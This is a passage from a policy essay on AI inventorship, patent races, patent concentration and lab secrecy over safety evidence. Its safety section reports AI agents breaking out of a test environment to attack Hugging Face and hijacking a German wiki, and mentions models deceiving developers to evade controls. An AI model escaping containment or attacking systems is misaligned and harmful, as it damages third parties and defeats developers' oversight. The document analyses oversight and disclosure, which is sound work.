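| Arriving early brings no extra chance of the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule limits every lab's research | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay sufficiently reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. When three labs race, the required reduction is about 0.083 for each month of delay, of which 0.075 is due to the race. Under a common rule, 0.0025 is enough. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach foreign competitors.

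These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then solves for how much an early arrival must matter for them to do so. The importance of the contest is therefore partly assumed. The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest ranges from 39% if the calculation removes the contest last to 91% if it removes the contest first.

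### Two labs, the same result

Two pairs of announcements in autumn 2026 offer a test of whether labs race when they have no patent to win. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day with a refutation by one of its own models. According to the Russian news report *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), the two labs reached the result independently. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month.

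Patent law does not protect a theorem, whoever proves it. An algorithm can sometimes form part of a patentable process, but OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, which no computer could hold. The labs therefore could not have been competing for an exclusive right to sell the algorithm.

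Similar models given similar problems may succeed at about the same time, so close finishes alone do not show that the labs were racing. Scientific American described a smaller case in which two groups submitted papers proving the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Both credited the core ideas to the same newly released OpenAI model. Neither group seems to have known about the other's work beforehand.

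The timing of the October papers is a little more suggestive of a race. Anthropic published the day after OpenAI's announcement, and that announcement may have prompted it to release its proof sooner than planned.

Both labs got credit for the mathematical result. If it had been patentable, a one-day gap could have given OpenAI all the rights and Anthropic none, so patents would have made this race fiercer.

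### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The evidence of a race is clearest for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can break down, with speeds growing without limit, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1m. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it started on 1 September after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026). Altman said that the rumors were about Anthropic's models and that OpenAI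 was curious whether its own could do the same.

The rumors concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had found a breakdown in the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They announced it 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Quanta Magazine reported.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method, Scientific American reported. He also asks whether their drafts helped OpenAI, because the pair had put them into Codex, the company's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster says the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck allegedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public.

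OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It acknowledges that the pair were first to prove their Euler result, which involves an outside force, and says its own agents proved a different version without one. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own paper. He says he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof that would have Buckmaster as lead author, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

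The similarity of the methods is weak evidence of copying. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and OpenAI's paper cites their work. Both teams could have started from the same publications. OpenAI also says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, including the two with an outside force.

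The question of training data is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. TNW says it would help settle the matter to know which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs show. No outside party has tested either account of the private conversations.

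After coming second, the pair went on, on 20 November, to release a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month.

### What the inventorship rule can explain

OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the $1m prize, so it spent millions for other reasons. If it spent $2m and the contest formula applied, winning rather than losing must have been worth at least $8m to the company. This estimate is rough because OpenAI also wanted to test its new model. But a famous proof can attract customers, investors and staff, and those rewards do not depend on who may be named as an inventor.

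Racing can also hurt a lab's reputation. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on what they called a severe misalignment of AI in their field. Within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The Leiden Declaration, another statement on AI in mathematics, is partly a response to companies that announce breakthroughs too early under pressure to outpace competitors, according to UC San Diego.

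The human-inventor rule therefore explains none of the races for mathematical results, and it probably explains little of the wider race. Leaders of several AI companies have said, in a statement that Anthropic's Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter, that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They were talking about automating AI research, where the reward is a better model.

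As a rough check using Gan's model, suppose that patents on what the models discover make up a tenth of the prize, which is a generous assumption, and that the rule eliminates them. A racing lab would then accept another month's delay in return for a hazard reduction of about 0.079, down from 0.083. The labs race slightly less hard, but the effect is far smaller than that of halving the importance of arriving early.

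The inventorship rule could matter more for drugs and materials, where an exclusive right is a large part of the reward. There, too, it should weaken the race compared with a system that let companies patent whatever their AI invents. But at present a company can usually name a chemist as the inventor, so the advantage of filing first is almost as large as it was before AI.

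## Whether ownership rules concentrate inventions in a few firms

Ownership rules could affect how many companies hold the results of AI research, though they may do little to speed up the race between labs. King warns that AI systems able to do science by themselves could concentrate scientific power. Patent law could add to this concentration by giving the owners of such systems exclusive rights to whatever the systems find.

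### The cost of one more invention

The "mega invention" that de Rassenfosse and colleagues describe, an AI system together with all its discoveries, favors companies that patent in bulk. Suppose a company spends $1bn building a system that finds battery materials, then $40,000 to find and patent each compound. The average cost per compound is about $10m if it patents 100 compounds and $140,000 if it patents 10,000. A rival would have to spend its own $1bn before patenting anything.

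Once the system exists, the company gains from patenting any compound worth more than $40,000. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect such systems to eventually produce large numbers of inventions worth very little. After that point, another patent is useful only because it enlarges the company's portfolio, so a patent for every invention may be too large a reward. But legislators would struggle to set a sensible cap, because the point differs between systems and only the owner knows where it is.

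A patent portfolio can be worth more than the sum of its patents. For example, a company planning a new battery has to check its design against every patent in a rival's portfolio and risks a lawsuit over any it misses. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Choi and Gerlach in which a larger portfolio for one company always weakens its rival's incentive to develop a new product.

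### If companies can patent what their AI finds

The company with the most computing power would then have the best chance of claiming a whole family of electrolytes first. Its rivals would need permission to use any of them until the patents expired, even if their own AI agents found the same compounds a week later.

Patents could also end up scattered among many owners, creating a patent thicket, which is a set of overlapping rights that a manufacturer has to clear before it can sell one product. Smartphone makers face this problem. If ten companies each held a patent on some part of a battery and each charged 3% of sales, the manufacturer would owe 30%.

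Large manufacturers often settle such disputes by cross-licensing, in which each lets the other use its patents. A start-up with two patents has little to trade. Cross-licensing also fails against patent assertion entities, companies that make money by enforcing patents, because they have no products that could infringe anyone else's patents. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think cheap AI-generated inventions would make it easier for these entities to build large portfolios.

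Patent offices would have to examine all these applications. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect offices to use AI to search the prior art, but they doubt that the offices' tools will be as good as those of the most advanced applicants. They also think the law may require a person to take part in each decision, which would limit how fast an office can work. They think longer delays are likely as a result.

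The USPTO faced mass filing on a smaller scale in the 1990s, when sequencing DNA became easy and companies filed huge numbers of applications on short gene fragments. The office estimated that clearing its queue would take one examiner more than 90 years and cost more than $20m. It successfully pressed for a stricter rule requiring applicants to explain what the underlying gene does. A similar rule for materials could require test results, which would make mass filing of untested compounds much more expensive.

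De Rassenfosse and colleagues also suggest letting a company have its AI system certified as reliably producing patentable inventions. The patent office would then presume that the system's later inventions qualified, and would recheck the system periodically. This would clear the queue of applications, but they acknowledge that it would probably make large portfolios and patent thickets worse. To offset this, certified patents could expire sooner or come with a duty to license on fair terms, though a shorter term might conflict with the international treaty that guarantees patents 20 years. Companies could still choose the slower process to get a stronger patent.

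There is little sign of a general surge in patent applications so far. U.S. applications fell 9% in 2025 after a record 2024, according to Quartz's *U.S. patent grants were down in 2025 after a record 2024*. However, the 18-month delay before applications are published would hide a recent surge from outsiders. South Korea's patent office is also worried enough about AI-written applications to have issued a guide against them.

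The human-inventor rule also restrains mass patenting. A person has to swear that they conceived each compound, and a chemist named on 3,000 patents in a year would struggle to defend that claim under cross-examination. The patent office rarely questions inventorship, so this matters little there, but it could make a very large portfolio weak in court.

### If companies cannot patent it

Without patents, companies that can develop and sell inventions themselves gain the advantage. De Rassenfosse and colleagues note that such companies may earn enough from their own products to manage without a patent, even though anyone can copy an unpatented invention.

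In the earlier electrolyte calculation, a company with high development costs lost money on two years of exclusive sales but made money on five. An established battery maker might get five years of exclusive sales without a patent, because it already has factories and long contracts with carmakers. A start-up with the same compound probably could not, and it would have no patent to license to the battery maker.

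Most patents are never sold, so the loss would fall on a minority of companies. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite an estimate that owners sell about 12–16% of American patents at some point, although this excludes licensing. Universities and small research companies depend on such deals far more than manufacturers do.

AI labs that find a new material are in the same position as the start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic don't make batteries, and a share of a customer's sales would be worth less without a patent. The human-inventor rule is therefore likely to favor established manufacturers over labs for compounds that anyone can analyse. But several manufacturers could make the same electrolyte once it was on sale, so the market would not necessarily have fewer sellers.

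Secret training methods could concentrate inventions in a few firms. If the lab with the most computing power finds the best methods and keeps them secret, as it probably would under any inventorship rule, rivals cannot license them or read about them.

### Obviousness when everyone has AI

The obviousness requirement could limit how much a company patents, because it asks what would be obvious to a hypothetical skilled person with the tools normally used in the field. If battery chemists normally use AI agents, the skilled person should have them too, and many compounds that would have surprised a chemist ten years ago might become obvious.

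De Rassenfosse and colleagues add that the skilled person might also be assumed to know more published work. American examiners may judge obviousness only against documents from the inventor's field or reasonably relevant to the problem, since a human inventor would not have read everything. An AI system can search all published work, so that limit would no longer be justified. Both changes would make patents harder to get.

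Ryan Abbott, who argued for Thaler, extended this reasoning in *Everything is Obvious* (2019). He concluded that if the skilled person has an AI system that can reach any invention, nobody can patent anything. The legal scholar Dan Burk replied in 2021 that such a machine was closer to science fiction, because AI works only within limits that people set.

Burk's reply is weaker now but still partly holds. The agents in the laboratory run by Fei and colleagues chose compositions by themselves, though within limits that people had set. Their results also count against Abbott's conclusion, because even late in the campaign only about one in 19 samples succeeded. American courts generally ask whether a skilled person would have had a reasonable expectation of success, and at that rate nobody could have expected any particular compound to work.

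The case for obviousness is that a skilled person with agents and robots could have found the compound by routinely trying 352 samples, without predicting which one would work. Courts will have to decide whether a discovery is obvious whenever a routine search would find it, or only when a skilled person could have expected it beforehand. If a routine search is enough, much of what labs find with their agents could become unpatentable, whoever they name as the inventor.

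Such a test would be awkward to apply. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that people differ, so one chemist can have an idea that other skilled chemists would not. It is much harder to distinguish the AI system that found a compound from an ordinary system that could have found it. An examiner could give a public model the same problem and see what it returned, but the model's training data would have to end before the filing date. Otherwise, the model might reproduce the answer from the patent application.

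Patent offices have moved slowly. In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public how AI affects the knowledge of the ordinary skilled person. Its 2024 and 2025 guidance on AI-assisted inventions dealt with inventorship and did not change the test for obviousness.

A higher bar for non-obviousness would shrink the largest patent portfolios, but it wouldn't help small inventors much, because it would apply equally to a chemist who spent three years finding a compound without AI. It could even favor a lab that keeps its best model to itself. That model might find compounds that no one could reach with the models on sale, so the lab's discoveries would clear the bar when its rivals' did not.

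### Publishing ideas in bulk

Anyone with an AI system can also block patents by publishing what the system produces, and enough of this prior art could make it very hard to patent anything in a field. De Rassenfosse and colleagues mention a project, All Prior Art, that already publishes machine-generated ideas for this purpose. A company might do the same so that nobody could stop it from working in an area. Some companies once did something similar with gene fragments.

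De Rassenfosse and colleagues question whether such publications would be "enabling", meaning that a skilled person could make the invention from the description. A bare list of ten million chemical formulas may fail that test for any compound that is hard to make. But if the skilled person is assumed to have AI agents that can work out a recipe from a formula, a much thinner description could be enough, which would make bulk publication more effective at blocking patents.

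Publishing discoveries in bulk could keep one company from owning a whole field, and it is cheaper than patenting them. But a company that needs a patent to justify expensive testing will avoid compounds that are already public. De Rassenfosse and colleagues say the consequences of such patent-free zones are unknown.

Published patent applications also add to the prior art everywhere. According to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, China accounted for more than 43,000 of the generative AI patent families (groups of applications covering one invention) published in 2024 and 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total. Chinese applicants file most of their patents only at home. Those patents give them no rights abroad but still narrow what everyone else can patent.

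Inventors may also accidentally create prior art against themselves. In *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026) think some recent American rulings suggest that typing an invention into a consumer chatbot makes it public. If judges agreed, someone working alone with a consumer account could immediately lose the chance of a patent in countries without a grace period. A company with a business account that promises confidentiality would be safer, and a lab running its own model would be safer still.

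### Who holds AI patents now

Figures on "AI patents" cover patents on AI systems, such as a way of training a model or routing questions to it, but not patents on the drugs or materials that AI systems have found. Most patent offices don't ask applicants whether AI was involved, so nobody can reliably count AI's discoveries. De Rassenfosse and colleagues recommend making applicants disclose AI involvement, partly so that researchers can measure how common such inventions are.

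Applicants filed 209,518 patent applications on AI worldwide in 2025, according to *IFI Insights* (2026), a report from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS. Samsung led with 2,162, followed by Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672. Together the three account for 2.7% of the total. The number of patents is a poor guide to their value, but by this count ownership is widely spread.

Large technology companies have far more patent filings than the newer AI labs. The table combines IFI CLAIMS's figures for US patent applications with WIPO's figures for patent families on generative AI.

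| Company | American AI applications, 2025 | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 671 | 1,083 |
| Microsoft | 585 | 865 |
| IBM | 460 | 821 |
| Nvidia | 401 | 497 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | No figure |

IFI CLAIMS found no AI patents for DeepSeek or xAI. PatentVest, a patent analytics company, counted more patent families for OpenAI, with a total of 69 in 2026, of which OpenAI had filed 49 itself. That is still few for a company of its size. WIPO takes OpenAI's approach as a sign that it relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, and notes that its patents cover product features such as image generation and text editing more than the basic design of models.

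The labs furthest ahead in AI do not hold the most AI patents. This fits the view that patents matter little to leadership in AI itself, but it is weak evidence about their importance in drugs and materials.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was the largest holder of generative AI patents, with 2,985 patent families. WIPO says the company filed virtually all of them in 2023. They made up roughly 8% of the world's generative AI families published in 2025, so one company can gain a noticeable share of a field's patents in a year. It is unclear how many of SoftBank's patents could be enforced.

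The number of published patent families on generative AI doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Only about 9% of the 2025 families covered two or more jurisdictions, which WIPO treats as a sign that the applicant expects commercial value. Some of the rest are too new for their owners to have filed abroad.

### Patent pledges and lawsuits

OpenAI pledged in October 2024 to use its patents only defensively and "in a way that supports innovation". Lawyers saw the pledge as a sign that the company expected lawsuits from competitors and patent assertion entities. Dina Blikshteyn, a patent lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024), called stockpiling patents for defense a well-established strategy. She also thought the pledge was partly public relations, at a time when authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI over copyright.

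OpenAI gives up little by making the pledge while it has so few patents, and the pledge doesn't change the contract terms that stop customers from using OpenAI's output to build competing models. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, rejects patents altogether. He told the television host Jay Leno that "patents are for the weak" and compared them to landmines that stop others from following. But xAI has sued OpenAI over trade secrets, so it still cares who uses its methods.

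Defensive patents protect a company against competitors that sell products, because it can sue them back, but they are useless against a patent owner that sells nothing. The labs now face several suits from outside the industry. In July 2026 a nonprofit that licenses the University of Tennessee's inventions sued Anthropic over patents on neural networks. Brittain of Reuters reported that this was thought to be the first patent case against the company. Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five AI patents soon afterward, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026).

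On 12 November 2026 Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a little-known Texas company, sued both OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware. The suit against Anthropic, reported in Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*, concerns attention, a technique that almost every large language model relies on to weigh how much each part of a text matters to the others.

Most of the available detail comes from a less reliable source. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents ChatGPT's analysis of the two complaints. According to this analysis, Flinn is suing over the same five patents in both cases. The inventors are Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, whose applications date from August 2015 and January 2016. The patents issued only in 2025 and contain 1,080 claims, an average of 216 each, though the company has so far accused the labs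 of infringing only a few of them. The accusations also cover reasoning, memory, searching stored documents and agents that write code.

No court has ruled on any of this. Flinn will have to show that the models work as the claims describe, which is difficult when the labs keep their designs secret. The patents may also be vulnerable to prior art, since researchers published work on attention for machine translation in 2014.

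The Flinn patents name human inventors, so the labs cannot use the rule that defeated Thaler as a defense. If the patents survive, they could make the industry more concentrated, because OpenAI and Anthropic can afford years of litigation or a license, while a small developer using the same technique might not. Small developers already face such suits. *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware* (Weld, 2026) reports that one patent owner sued five companies that make transcription and customer service products in May 2026.

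The complaints also give the labs a reason to say less about their models, because patent owners can use what a lab publishes in later complaints. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Flinn's evidence includes Anthropic's "extended thinking" feature and OpenAI's reasoning models, and both companies have publicly acknowledged using the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models.

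## What secrecy means for information about AI safety

Labs have commercial reasons to say little about their models, and patent lawsuits now give them a legal reason too. Some of the information they withhold would help other people judge or reduce the dangers of AI, but the human-inventor rule affects only part of it. A method that makes models safer can be an invention, so the rule could influence whether a lab shares it. Evidence about a model's risks, such as test results and incident records, is not an invention, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Advances that would be dangerous to publish may be inventions, but keeping them secret could be safer.

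### Methods that make models safer

Suppose a lab's AI agents find a training method that makes models less likely to deceive people. If nobody at the lab conceived the method, the lab cannot get a valid US patent on it, so it must either publish the method or keep it secret. If the lab keeps it secret, its rivals go on releasing models trained without it, which deceive people more often.

There is good evidence for the first step in this chain, that AI does a growing share of labs' research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to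 AI but called that figure subjective.

The rest of the argument is weaker. METR mainly saw AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. A researcher who has the idea and leaves the experiments to agents can still be the inventor, so most safety methods probably still have a human who can be named on a patent.

A patent would also have to be worth having, and patents on training methods protect their owners poorly because infringement is hard to detect. Google has held an American patent on the transformer since 2019, but the whole industry uses the design. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, so in practice most developers could use a safety method it patented.

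Labs have published some of their most important safety methods. In March 2022 OpenAI described how it trained a model to follow instructions by having people rank its answers. That December Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Both papers gave rivals enough detail to build on.

A lab loses less by publishing a safety method than by publishing an electrolyte, because it is also safer when its rivals use the safety method. Suppose each of three labs has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost every lab $50bn, and one lab finds a method that halves that risk. If it keeps the method secret, the combined risk falls from about 6% to 5%. If all three labs use it, the risk falls to about 3%. Publishing saves the lab an expected $1bn a year if its rivals adopt the method.

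The lab would still hide the method if keeping it from rivals was worth more than $1bn a year. That is most likely when a safety method also makes the model more useful, as did OpenAI's ranking method, which was similar to one used in training ChatGPT. A patent could then help, because the lab could publish the method and charge rivals for using it. Losing that option could push the lab toward secrecy, but only if the method is commercially valuable, has no human inventor and leaves enough trace for the owner to catch infringers. Few safety methods are likely to meet all three conditions.

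No lab is publicly known to have withheld a safety method because it had no inventor to name, though a hidden method would leave little trace. The nearest example is OpenAI's decision in September 2024 not to show users the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. Outside researchers could have used that text to look for signs of deception. OpenAI cited competitive advantage, user experience, and its own wish to monitor the reasoning. The decision did not depend on inventorship, and a patent would not have changed it.

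### Test results and incidents

Nobody can patent the fact that a model failed a test, so trade secret law is more relevant. An unreleased model's score could qualify as a trade secret, since it would show competitors how far ahead the lab is. An embarrassing incident, such as a lab's agents breaking into somebody's server, fits less well because a rival cannot use the news to build a better model.

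A company doesn't have to prove that something is a trade secret before withholding it. Its employment contracts, internal policies and agreements with outsiders can cover far more information than trade secret law does. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that claims of trade secrecy can hide self-serving choices and should not be taken at face value. They quote two other legal scholars, Graves and Katyal, who observed that companies have learned to stall calls for disclosure by labelling embarrassing information confidential.

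Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how much a published version can leave out. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

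The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but didn't convey how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold, and this difference affected a judgment about safety. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

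Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months and disclosed the incident only after independent researchers had revealed it. The company has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards. There is no evidence that it delayed disclosure to protect a trade secret.

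Sometimes the company itself doesn't know about a safety failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had got out. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state is right, the public got false reassurance, which is a different problem from secrecy and which no trade secret exception would excuse.

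### Who decides what evaluators publish

One way to deal with confidential evidence is to show it to outsiders the public can trust. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In private, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026), which cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same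 time.

The second measure would make it harder for evaluators to compare labs. METR made such a comparison in a pilot study in early 2026 covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under a strict ban, an evaluator would need a separate team for each lab, and the teams could share little.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting sign-off over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators are free to disclose that the cuts were extensive.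 Stan also mentions a contract already in use that lets reviewers publish confidential details without the lab's consent, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account unless the labs' terms vary a great deal.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic could still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, and METR's study of research at Anthropic soon showed how much the power to require redactions matters.

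METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the evaluators' conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted items were hard even to describe without revealing them. By METR's own account, readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

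Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

METR's earlier reports suffered less:

| METR's subject | Effect of the company's redactions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | None on the conclusions |
| AI agents inside four labs, February to March 2026 | None that mattered, except where the report notes one |
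| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

In the GPT-5 case, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts as details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. For the study of four labs, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a similar statement about the conclusions. Three cases cannot establish a trend, but heavier redaction in the last one makes sense, because evidence about how fast a lab improves its models is closer to its trade secrets than evidence about how a finished model behaves.

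Redaction has not stopped evaluators from criticising the labs. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely framed to reveal much about overall risk.

The labs' fear of leaks has some basis too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target for attackers, even if its staff never move to a competitor.

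Funding also affects an evaluator's independence. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet. An evaluator that depends on a lab's fees may accept a redaction it would otherwise contest.

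### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of confidential information. OpenAI and the researchers agree on little else about the dismissals.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few specifics. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan.

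The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they made public on 8 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak answered that talking to METR was his job, and Nolan reports that he describes himself as OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behavior open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

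CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling its investigation "thorough". Without seeing the materials, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers gave away something a competitor could use or only something OpenAI preferred to keep private. The letter warns that the dismissals have made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

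The researchers probably have little legal protection. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says that Californian law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect the latter group, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. Federal trade secret law similarly gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. METR is a private nonprofit, so this immunity would not cover disclosures to it.

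This dispute was about confidential information, so a patent could not have prevented it, whoever the inventors were. A company can enforce its confidentiality policies by dismissing an employee long before any court considers what the information was.

### What disclosure rules let companies withhold

Three recent sets of rules ask labs for safety information, and each one leaves room for secrets.

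| Rule | What the company must do | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 (voluntary) | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
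| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 (voluntary) | Work with independent external auditors or evaluators | Potentially anything, since hiring an auditor is not a promise to publish |

SB 53 covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500m. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. These conditions allow the state to check a redaction later, but the company does not need approval before publication.

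The law's definition of an incident also limits what companies must report to the state. Under the version passed in 2025, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's servers could therefore fall outside the definition. Reports that companies file are exempt from California's public records law.

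The EU distinguishes more clearly between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Companies that signed the code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without commercial redactions. Officials must keep any trade secrets in them confidential. The public gets summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the companies may remove sensitive commercial information from them. Voters and independent scientists therefore get no more information than competitors do.

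Anthropic, which signed the White House accord, says the companies pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord relies on these auditors, but one with a weak contract could find a serious problem and be unable to publish it. The talks over evaluators' terms suggest that the labs' lawyers will pay attention to the clause on publication.

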